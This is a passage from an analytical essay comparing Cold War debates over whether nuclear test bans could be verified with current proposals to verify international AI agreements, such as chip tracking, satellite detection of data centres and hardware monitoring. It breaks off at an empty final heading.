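| Claim | View of monitoring | Basis at the time | Later evidence | Verdict |
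|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, 1959: 100 to 500 Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year would look like a 5 kt test | Pessimistic | Two well-recorded explosions, old earthquake counts | About none, by the early 1970s | Wrong |
| American officials, 1959: first motion identifies tests only down to about 20 kt, not 5 kt | Pessimistic | The same two explosions | First motion proved very unreliable, but better methods replaced it | Right about first motion |
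| Teller and Latter, 1959–60: a cavity could make 300 kt look like 1 kt | Pessimistic | Theory, small chemical explosions | A factor of about 70, and a cavity far larger than any known | Wrong |
| US government, 1981–90: Soviet tests "likely" exceeded 150 kt | Pessimistic | Too small a bias correction | The largest tests were about the size expected at 150 kt | Wrong, though a small excess is possible |
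| Barker, 1987: Soviet yields are uncertain by a factor of two | Pessimistic | P-waves alone, uncalibrated site | Four published Soviet yields matched seismic estimates within a factor of 1.3 | Right only without calibration |
| CIA, August 1997: Russia probably tested | Pessimistic | Two distant stations, activity at the test site | An earthquake under the Kara Sea | Wrong |
| Turnbull, 1998: many countries could muffle a test | Pessimistic | Sterling, Azgir, mining practice | No known nuclear test in a mined cavity; experts' limits run from about 1 to 10 kt | Unsettled |
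| Lott, 1999: a tester could hide 70 kt | Pessimistic | The right factor, but no allowance for the cavity | No known cavity comes close to the size required | Wrong |
| Robinson, 1999: nobody can verify zero yield | Pessimistic | Tiny nuclear yields look like chemical explosions | Still true | Right, for very small tests |
| US government, since 2019: Russia and China have broken zero yield | Pessimistic | Secret intelligence, one weak signal | Outsiders can neither confirm nor refute it | Unsettled |
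| Bethe Panel, 1958: signals grow as the 1.2 power of yield | Optimistic | Quarry blasts | About the 0.8 power in Nevada | Wrong |
| Geneva experts, 1958: about 170 posts could identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kt or more | Optimistic | Rainier alone | First motion failed, but other methods would have worked | Wrong about the method, probably right about the network |
| Soviet negotiators, 1960: events deeper than 60 km need no inspection | Optimistic | Nobody can test that deep | Analysts placed the Gnome test at 130 km | Wrong |
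| Sykes and Evernden, 1982: networks can monitor a total ban despite evasion | Optimistic | Two decades of recorded tests | True above a few kilotons, and lower where stations are close | Right, except for small tests |

The doubters were right that some tests are too small for anyone to monitor from a distance, but they were wrong, usually by a wide margin, about how large a hidden test could be. Their opponents' errors could be just as big. Because first motion was their only method, the Geneva experts should have said that the smallest test they could identify was about 20 kilotons, not 5. On the doubters' side, Latter's decoupling factor was also about four times too high.

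But the pessimistic errors lasted longer. American seismologists corrected the optimistic Geneva figure within about four months. The inflated count of Soviet earthquakes lasted about three years, Latter's factor seven, and the accusations about Soviet yields nine. This is probably because a government that fears secret tests looks hardest for mistakes that would make it miss one.

### Thin data and neglected data

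Romney's estimates early in 1959 were reasonable, even if they were wrong. Almost any careful estimate from the data he had then would have been discouraging, and he changed his figures when the data improved.

The charge that Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons is harder to excuse. Van der Vink and Paine write that Americans recognized the bias in the mid-1960s, after the Longshot explosion. Yet officials were still reporting "likely" violations in 1988.

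Lott had even less excuse, because the Office of Technology Assessment had published the size of the necessary cavity eleven years before he spoke. Senator Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test, and said that North Korea, China and Russia could all conduct significant tests undetected. According to Sykes, no senator challenged any of these claims.

The Kara Sea event was one of several false alarms. Sykes lists four other small tremors near Novaya Zemlya, in 1986, 1992, 1995 and January 1996, that some American officials found suspicious or could not identify. He concludes that all were earthquakes. Had the 1996 tremor been a tamped nuclear explosion, its yield would have been about 4 tons. Anyone watching for secret tests will raise some false alarms. These do little harm if officials withdraw them promptly, but the CIA did not do so in 1997.

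Some optimists were right without good grounds. In April 1959 Khrushchev said that all tests could be policed, and from November 1961 his negotiators said that each country's own instruments were enough. Nobody could reliably tell small explosions from earthquakes then. By the late 1960s the Soviet position was roughly correct for tests above a few kilotons, but in 1961 an American president had no reason to accept it.

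### Merton's bank and three tests

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Their false belief leads them to act in a way that makes it true. Merton called the result a "reign of error" because the believers can then cite events as proof that they were right from the start. He also gives the example of two nations that believe war is inevitable and arm against each other until it breaks out.

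A self-fulfilling doubt about a test ban would work the same way. Officials believe that nobody could police a ban, so they refuse one. Without a ban they get no stations or inspectors inside the other country, so monitoring stays poor and they conclude that they were right. For this to have happened, three things must be true:

- The doubt was false, or at least avoidable, at the start.
- It changed what people did.
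- What they did kept verification poor.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first, but in 1959 the existing stations really could not police a ban. For a treaty, the relevant question was whether the stations it would create could do so. If they could, the doubt was avoidable.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a belief changed anything by asking whether people would have acted differently if they had believed otherwise and everything else had stayed the same. Biggs applies this test to one of Merton's own examples, in which white Americans denied black children good schools because they thought the children less intelligent. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly a rationalisation for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have produced better schools.

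Critics often accuse the doubters both of using verification as an excuse and of preventing a test ban by raising doubts. If an official would have opposed a ban anyway, his doubts about verification did not cause his opposition, but they could still have changed the outcome by persuading someone else.

#### Before the 1963 treaty

Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network would have monitored the world down to magnitude 3. If the later formulas are extended to such small events, that magnitude corresponds to a tamped test of about 70 tons in Nevada tuff or 12 tons at the main Soviet site. With a decoupling factor of 70, it corresponds to a muffled test of about 3 kilotons at the Soviet site. A treaty network could therefore eventually have monitored tests of the size that worried Eisenhower's advisers and removed their doubt, but only after someone developed the method of comparing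 surface waves with P-waves.

The claim that a 300-kiloton underground test could be hidden certainly changed what Eisenhower did in 1959, when he decided that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. Sykes says the claim was a major factor in the American decision to seek only a limited treaty in 1963. His explanation fits 1959 better than July 1963, when Harriman still began by proposing a complete ban and Khrushchev refused to admit any inspectors.

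The lack of a complete ban kept monitoring poor in one respect, because no American seismometers stood near the Soviet test site until 1986. Monitoring from outside the country improved quickly. The doubts of 1959 were therefore partly self-fulfilling, though the Soviet Union also contributed a good deal to this outcome.

#### The dispute over yields

In the 1980s the doubts were plainly avoidable, and American decisions prolonged them. Ratifying the 1974 treaty would have led to an exchange of yield data, and seismic stations in Kazakhstan would have measured the bias. But it is much less clear that doubt caused those decisions. Reagan opposed a complete ban on other grounds, and Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote that some of his colleagues welcomed a technique that used up time.

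Biggs adds that in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some participants misunderstand what is happening, as depositors do when they think their bank was always insolvent. An official who deliberately keeps a question open does not misunderstand it, but a member of Congress might have, if he thought the uncertainty came from the limits of seismology when it came partly from a refusal to collect data. The 1980s look more like a case of some people preserving a doubt that others sincerely held than like Merton's bank run.

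#### The 1999 vote

The main technical doubt of 1999, that nobody could verify zero yield, was correct and still is. Lott's claim about 70 kilotons was false, but party loyalty and early lobbying had probably decided the vote by then. The signatories kept building the monitoring network after the Senate rejected the treaty. The rejection helped delay on-site inspections, which require the treaty to be in force, but American ratification alone would not have brought it into force, because other required countries had not ratified it either.

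| | Before 1963 | 1980s | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the doubt false or avoidable? | Avoidable, in time, above a few kilotons | Yes | Not for zero yield; yes for 70 kt |
| Did it change what people did? | Strongly in 1959, less by 1963 | Possibly in Congress; probably not in the White House | Some votes, probably not the result |
| Did that keep verification poor? | Inside the Soviet Union | Yes, until about 1988 | Only by helping to delay inspections |

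### How doubts could last

The doubts were self-fulfilling mainly through their effect on access. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could improve their instruments, but they needed Soviet consent to record the regional waves from a small Soviet test or to measure local explosions of known size and position. A treaty was the most likely way to get that consent. The first private American stations in Kazakhstan came 28 years after the Geneva experts' report.

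At times, something other than American doubts kept the stations out. The Soviets refused to accept large numbers of them in the early 1960s. In 1979, during talks on a complete ban, the Americans proposed putting one of their own stations at Obninsk, in Russia, without waiting for agreement on a larger network. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviets accepted a few months later, but that by then Washington had decided it could not supply the equipment because of export controls imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

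Doubts also lasted because officials did not gather or release data. The White House turned down 12 stations in 1987, and the government withheld yields that the Soviets had supplied. When campaigners sued for the yields, the Department of Energy argued that evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay and that nobody could make it reveal what it knew about the Soviet position. The judge noted that if Moscow had already agreed, there was nothing left to negotiate. He dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

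After 1999 some opponents of the treaty wanted the United States to stop helping to build the monitoring network. In *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Spring (2001) urged the government not to carry out any part of the treaty, and the network in particular, until the Senate approved it. He cited the Senate's constitutional role and suggested a separate treaty on monitoring instead. But if senators reject a treaty because monitoring is poor and refuse to improve monitoring until they have approved the treaty, neither step can come first. Sykes warned that several countries might stop sharing data if Congress cut off US funding, which then covered about a quarter of the network's cost.

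The standard for verification also became stricter. By the late 1960s monitors could police the limit of about 20 kilotons that the United States had proposed in 1960. In 1999 the official U.S. goal, set by presidential directive, was to identify hidden tests of "about a few kilotons" across broad areas of the world. Critics such as James Woolsey, Clinton's first director of central intelligence, objected instead that nobody could verify a limit of zero.

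The treaty's supporters, as well as its doubters, moved the standard. Supporters chose to ban tests of any size, partly because countries without nuclear weapons resented an exemption for small ones, and critics may fairly judge a treaty by its own terms. But better seismometers can only lower the monitoring threshold, never bring it to zero, so this doubt can persist however much monitoring improves.

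The current US accusations against Russia and China are of this kind. The State Department's latest findings, quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025), are that Russia has carried out supercritical tests since 1996 and that China's past use of containment chambers is a reason for concern. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that a government can call such an activity an experiment, so a disagreement over definitions easily becomes an accusation about intent.

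### Doubts that led to better monitoring

Merton mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy in a footnote. A "suicidal prophecy" changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. The seismology programme of the 1960s is a good example. Officials funded it because they thought monitoring was inadequate, and within a decade seismologists, Romney among them, had removed most of the grounds for that complaint.

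Doubts about verification were only one reason for the research that improved monitoring. Richards and Zavales say that the United States and the Soviet Union began their research because seismology seemed to have fallen short in the test-ban talks and because each country wanted to know about the other's underground weapons tests. The second reason would have remained even if they had changed their minds about a treaty. Monitoring also might not have improved faster under a complete ban, because a ban would have ended the weapons tests that supplied much of the data.

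Expert doubts about verification both helped and hindered monitoring. They led to funding for instruments, arrays and theory, but the lack of a treaty kept the instruments out of the places where they would have been most useful. The research also took too long to affect the Moscow talks of 1963.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the 1980s. The demand for the CORRTEX cable delayed ratification, but it led to foreign inspectors working at both countries' test sites. Van der Vink and Paine, who thought the demand was largely a diversion, accept that this set a useful precedent for intrusive verification under a complete ban.

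### Whether verification was the real dispute

Many writers have concluded that people argued about verification when they really disagreed about whether to stop testing. SIPRI called such arguments "surrogates" for disagreements about military doctrine, and Sykes calls them "proxies". *Science, Diplomacy and Nuclear Dealmaking* (2025), a conference paper, adds that nuclear agreements are often meant to settle political conflicts that go beyond the technical questions.

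The political scientist Nancy Gallagher offers a more careful version of this argument. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that governments agree on verification when the key players want a treaty and think that workable verification will not cost too much. In her account, rivals face real technical difficulties in catching each other cheating, since inspection can also serve as spying, and people who do not want a treaty exploit these difficulties and make them worse in order to block it. In her later book, which extends to the Clinton administration, she argues that American assumptions about verification themselves made stable agreement on test limits harder.

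There is good evidence for her view. Teller opposed the 1963 treaty even though it left underground tests legal. The Reagan administration announced that a complete ban was not a priority even if monitors could verify it satisfactorily. Spring first says that the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty partly because it was unverifiable, but then gives eight reasons for continuing to reject it. These concern ageing warheads, new weapons, missiles, scientific hurdles and political pressure at home, and none is about whether monitors can catch other countries cheating.

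SIPRI gives an example from another field. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported that the Soviets were complying well with the agreements from the strategic arms limitation talks. Politics had changed but monitoring had not when the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and emphatically rejected the agreements.

Supporters of arms control could be just as selective. In 1959 the Soviet scientists left out the Nevada readings that made monitoring look hard. SIPRI's *Verification* mocks both "professional fear-mongers" with their bizarre cheating schemes and enthusiasts who reassured people that satellites could read car number plates from 200 kilometres up.

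But some people's positions changed with the data, which would not have happened if verification had been only a proxy. Eisenhower wanted a complete ban and gave it up for a time because of bad seismic estimates. Kennedy asked for fewer inspections as the earthquake counts fell. The proxy view fits people at either end of the debate, such as Teller, but it fits the presidents who had to decide less well. It also explains why better monitoring since 1999 has not brought the treaty back to a vote in the Senate, though party politics would too.

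### The case for caution

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, gives the conservative reply in *Wellen and Ford*, an exchange about arms control. He argues that there would be little need for arms control if the other side were trustworthy, and that if it is not, a country that keeps its own promises must be very sure that its rival does too. The Stimson Center explains more neutrally that people disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable because they assume different things about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the chances of responding to it. Two honest experts could therefore accept the same seismology and still disagree about a treaty.

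The Soviet Union gave Americans reason to be cautious when it prepared its huge 1961 test series during a moratorium without their noticing. Chayes (2006) gives another example, from biological weapons. A 1979 outbreak of anthrax near a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk remained a mystery until the political climate improved and the Soviet Union released more information. Chayes also shows that too much suspicion can mislead, citing the Iraqi trucks that the American government wrongly identified as mobile weapons laboratories.

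Sverdlovsk is stronger evidence for caution about activity inside buildings than about underground explosions. Soviet secrecy could hide a laboratory or preparations for a test, but it could not keep the seismic waves from a 20-kiloton explosion from crossing the border. That secrecy therefore gave good reason to worry about tests muffled in underground cavities, very small tests and a sudden resumption of testing, but little reason to believe in a hidden 70-kiloton test.

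Soviet secrecy was a reason to want more information. How doubters responded to offers of data helps distinguish caution from obstruction. In 1963 Kennedy wanted more automatic seismic stations than Khrushchev would give him, and wanted them closer to the earthquakes, as a worried but serious negotiator would. Caution about Soviet secrecy cannot explain why the White House complained in 1987 that seismologists lacked data but refused the stations that would have supplied it.

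Motives are still easy to misjudge. In New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford, who belonged to the State Department's verification bureau, recalls the department's quarrel over verifying a nuclear agreement with North Korea. Diplomats suspected the verification staff of making impossible demands to wreck the talks, while the staff suspected the diplomats of wanting a deal so badly that they hardly cared about cheating. Ford trusted that both suspicions were wrong.

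### Advisers with a stake in testing

Van der Vink and Paine attribute the failures of the 1980s to a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify further limits on testing also opposed those limits. The problem dates back at least to 1955, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the weapons laboratories, published a report on fallout that many critics attacked as a biased defence of testing. In 1958 the commission gave the 250-mile figure for Rainier, which it soon had to correct.

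Another example is a cost estimate from May 1960. Two days before American negotiators proposed 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union, Secretary of State Christian Herter learned that a study sponsored by the Defense Department put the cost of installing them at $1 billion to $5 billion. According to Richards and Zavales, the plan included large airfields and hired icebreakers to bring in supplies. Within a few weeks officials found the estimate was inflated and declared the study invalid.

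These errors all favoured the institutions that made them, but an adviser's employer did not reliably predict his conclusions. Members of the weapons laboratories agreed to the Bethe Panel's fairly hopeful report. Livermore contradicted the government's accusations about Soviet yields, and the laboratory directors gave the 1996 treaty conditional support.

The critics, including van der Vink and Paine, also had interests. Seismologists in general benefited whichever side was winning, because both a doubtful government and a treaty required their instruments. Richards and Zavales acknowledge more than two decades of support from military research agencies, which makes it harder to dismiss their criticism of the old military estimates as partisan.

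Secrecy did more damage than experts' vested interests alone. Rivals soon challenge an expert with a stake in the outcome if his data are public, as they did the Atomic Energy Commission over the Rainier test. The Air Force's inflated earthquake count lasted for years because few outsiders could examine it. The President's Science Advisory Committee and later the Office of Technology Assessment could check such claims without depending on the laboratories. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Sykes thinks its absence hampered the analysis of the treaty in 1999.

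### What nobody can rerun

To judge whether a doubt was self-fulfilling, we have to estimate what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs notes that experimenters can sometimes test this, for example by giving teachers false information about their pupils' ability. No one can run such an experiment on a treaty, and in the test-ban cases too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of the doubts. For example, knowing the true earthquake counts in 1960 might have closed the gap over inspections, but the U-2 would still have been shot down.

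The closest thing to an experiment came after 1986, when Americans gained access to Kazakhstan. Better data followed, and by 1990 the United States had stopped calling violations likely, as one would expect if lack of access had sustained the doubt. But the Cold War was ending in the same years, so the Bush administration also had political reasons to drop the accusation.

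## What the test-ban record shows about doubts over verifying AI agreements

Proposed treaties on the most powerful AI systems raise the same question that held up the test ban, whether one country could tell if another was cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. Many people working on the problem look to nuclear arms control for guidance, but few discuss test bans in particular.

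*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet missiles, and nuclear tests. Baker, who did the research as a contractor with OpenAI, found that the strongest monitoring system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures, though weaker early systems had missed serious violations. He concluded with "qualified optimism", arguing that governments could verify limits on the largest AI projects with no more difficulty than they had overcome in the nuclear case, if they made two preparations. They would need affordable ways to inspect computer chips without exposing secrets, and they should set up an incomplete system early that they could strengthen later.

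Baker discusses test bans in only a few paragraphs of his paper. He wrote that there had been no clear, prominent violation of a test ban, and credited the international network with detecting all six North Korean tests. Neither point is much evidence about the very small tests that the United States now accuses Russia and China of conducting.

Later writers mostly use other treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), cites the 1987 missile treaty as a case where new verification methods made an agreement possible. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol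 on the ozone layer. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, comes closer to the test ban by proposing a global AI monitoring network partly modeled on the CTBTO. Unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections, so that no state has to accuse another.

The main exception is *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which starts from the gap in 1963 between three inspections and seven. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks AI verification could get stuck in a loop. Monitoring that reveals more about compliance also reveals more secrets, so the inspected country restricts it. The restrictions leave doubt, and opponents at home use the doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

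The test-ban talks went through something like this loop, but also show a way out. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven as seismology improved, because most of the improvement came from instruments outside the Soviet Union. An important question is therefore whether AI monitors could also do more from outside.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the most sceptical argument. It argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. This is a strong objection to a treaty about how an AI system will behave, but a weaker one to a treaty about how much computing a developer may use, because that is a physical quantity. The argument also makes nuclear verification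 sound more clear-cut than it was, since American and Soviet experts interpreted the same recordings differently in 1959.

### What monitors would have to check

Developers train large AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Most proposals regulate this computing power, or "compute", because inspectors can count chips but cannot easily keep track of data and algorithms. An agreement might ban training runs that use more than a certain number of calculations, or require safety tests before a company releases a model.

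In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four parts. Monitors must confirm that developers trained and used their declared models as they said, and that those models pass the agreed tests. They must also confirm that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. A cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to evade.

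The RAND paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Record what the chips did, for confidential checking | Some exist, but with unsolved security problems |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Compare the data passing through with the declared work | Needs design, manufacture and testing |
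| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies, intercepted signals and hacking | In use for other treaties, effectiveness unclear |

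Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They expect new features inside chips to take several years to spread, while separate devices might need only several months of focused work. The RAND paper mostly agrees on what is missing but is more cautious, saying that cheats could probably get around both the chip features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

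The Oxford scheme is meant to let a country prove what it computed without revealing its secrets. Hardware in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the data and programs in use. Later the country sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there check that the originals match the fingerprint and that the work followed the rules, and they release only the result.

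AI systems are harder to monitor in use than in training. The RAND paper's proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the paper acknowledges that a powerful model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best freely available models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading ones. Monitors might therefore check what large companies offer to the public, but a rule covering every copy of a model would have the same problem as a zero-yield test ban, because some violations would always be too small to detect. Harack and colleagues expect only "limited" verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work.

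### Signals, thresholds and sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, supply the closest thing AI has to a monitoring threshold, and many of the other AI figures in this comparison. (A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI developers use.)

| | Underground test ban | AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signal | Seismic waves that cross borders | Heat and power use, which do not show what the chips compute |
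| Threshold that matters | Roughly 1 kt and above for advanced weapons, and fairly stable | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations in current proposals, and likely to fall |
| Number of sites | A few known test sites, though a tester could dig elsewhere | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and thousands of smaller ones |
| Secrecy | Inspectors might see nearby military sites | Secret and permitted work may share the same chips |
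| Pace of change | Slow for weapons, faster for seismology | Very fast |
| Research before a treaty | Possible from outside, but limited without local data | Possible on a country's own chips, but hidden sites remain difficult |

The most important difference between nuclear tests and AI training runs is in the signals they produce. An underground explosion sends waves across borders whether or not the tester wants it to, while a training run only uses electricity and heats a building. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment of a large data centre, but not the calculations inside. The proposed AI monitoring network would copy the layout of the test-ban network, but it would rely on power-grid data, chip-export records, cloud-computing patterns and voluntary reports, much of which the monitored country could withhold or falsify.

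Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Smaller centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The estimate depends on a single computer program that searched satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are about as little evidence as the two explosions behind Romney's testimony in 1959, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a country actively concealed it.

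Whether a threshold of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on what the treaty bans. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would prohibit training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. A hidden site of that size would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the middle one in a month. It would need almost eight years to reach the highest, or over nine months with ten times as many chips.

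The same satellites could therefore be adequate for verifying one treaty and nearly useless for another. Similarly, verifying a ban on tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 was very different from verifying a complete ban, but people in the test-ban debates often argued about whether "a test ban" was verifiable without saying which one they meant.

### How a fixed limit would age

The yield a country needs for a useful test has changed little over the decades, and is still around 10 kilotons for a light hydrogen bomb. Each improvement in seismology therefore made a test ban easier to police. In AI, however, the amount of computing that matters keeps falling because developers find more efficient methods.

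Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They measured the price of running finished models on tests of mathematics, science and games, so the figure does not describe how much computing it takes to train a model. But it can illustrate what would happen to a fixed limit if training requirements fell at the same rate. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would, after t years, take

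C = 10²⁷ / 13ᵗ

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 8 years |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 months |
| 2 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours |

After a year, the treaty would still ban runs of 10²⁷ operations, but a developer could reach the capability that worried the negotiators with a thirteenth as many. That smaller run would be legal, and a site at the edge of detection could finish it in seven months. If the yield needed for a useful nuclear test had fallen as quickly, it would have dropped from 10 kilotons to 59 tons within two years, below the 90 tons that distant stations can reliably detect in Asia.

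The computation needed for training could be falling considerably more slowly than the price. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies, neither of which reduces the number of operations needed. The fall also slows with time. The full report of Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) gives an average fall of 47 per cent a quarter, but the summary puts the rate at 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by other methods that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. If training requirements fell only threefold a year, a site with 10,000 H100s could match the capability within a year's work after about 23 months, rather than ten months at the faster rate. At either rate, a limit that nobody could revise would soon be out of date.

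A treaty could let a technical body lower the limit every year, but monitors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would break down there first. A lower limit does much less harm to checks inside declared data centres, where monitors can watch each chip. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small data centres, and still thought their scheme could work.

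### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, recommends tracking chips instead of trying to find rogue data centres. This is plausible because only a few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A test ban has no equivalent, since nobody can police underground tests by tracking drilling equipment. The closer model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material.

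Tracking works best for chips that factories have not yet made. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips in existence to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those chips are roughly as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for 100 hidden sites, each near the limit of what satellites can detect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips.

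The clearest way doubts about AI verification could become self-fulfilling is by delaying the tracking of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If governments put off tracking because they think verification is hopeless, they will later have to find many more chips whose locations nobody recorded. Delay did not have this effect on the test ban, where more underground tests gave seismologists more data.

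The IAEA's history also shows that the test-ban record alone gives too hopeful a picture of how easily monitors find undeclared sites. The agency's original agreements let inspectors check the nuclear facilities that countries declared, and the negotiators apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in secret facilities, some in buildings next to declared ones, and the inspectors found out only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments then gave the agency stronger powers. In Baker's account, inspections under the original agreements also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Hidden data centres are more like these facilities than like hidden nuclear tests, because they send out no seismic waves.

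The cost of inspections is probably a smaller obstacle. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of checking the largest AI projects would be no higher than what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022. His estimate predates much of the growth in data centres, so the real cost may be higher.

### Secrecy

Khrushchev thought inspectors would spy, and an owner of advanced AI has at least as much reason to worry. Daley points out that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a monitor who wanted only to measure a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its weak points are.

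The sealed seismic stations that scientists proposed in 1962 were meant to solve the same problem with a machine instead of a visitor. The host had to believe that the box recorded only ground motion, and the other side had to believe that the host had not tampered with it. Both sides would need to trust a monitoring device in a data centre in the same way. Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the AI chip partly because these could be made with older, simpler methods that would let both sides check them. By contrast, nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it.

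*AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Daley agrees that engineers should try to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but says that whether this would work against a hostile state "remains conjecture". Researchers have made a start by measuring and reducing leaks of other information in six limited tasks. If the tools did work, negotiators could offer inspections that reveal only what a treaty allows. Kennedy's negotiators could not offer this, because human inspectors cannot help noticing other things.

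AI verification would also have to be fast. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that warnings should come before a country gains any meaningful advantage. A nuclear test is one step in a long programme, so discovering it a few days later still leaves time to respond. But a developer can copy a finished AI model immediately. Daley concludes that monitors must be able to detect a forbidden training run before it ends.

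### Research before a treaty

Project Vela showed that research could transform monitoring without a comprehensive treaty. AI researchers have one advantage over the seismologists of the 1960s, for whom measurements in Nevada were a poor guide to Kazakhstan because the rock was different. A given model of chip works the same way in any country, so engineers can learn much of what they need to know by testing a monitoring device in their own data centres. They would still need access to foreign designs, such as the Ascend chips that Huawei makes and uses in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated from outside that this site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Such estimates measure the size of a known site but don't show what its owners do with it.

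AI researchers also face a difficulty that seismologists did not. Unlike earthquakes, people who want to evade a rule on computing will adapt to better detection methods, and they may have powerful AI systems to help them. Scher and Thiergart think it may be very hard to build verification mechanisms that could withstand highly capable AI. AI could help the monitors too, and nobody knows which side would gain more. Bethe was right to expect that progress in seismology would favour detection, but that is weak evidence that progress in AI will do the same.

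Daley uses the Group of Scientific Experts as a model for cooperation before a treaty. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. Experts from rival countries can evidently build shared technical knowledge before their governments agree on a treaty. But Daley says two decades is too long for AI, and proposes short rounds of joint testing to find out what each verification method detects, how quickly it works, and what secrets it reveals.

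### Which inferences hold

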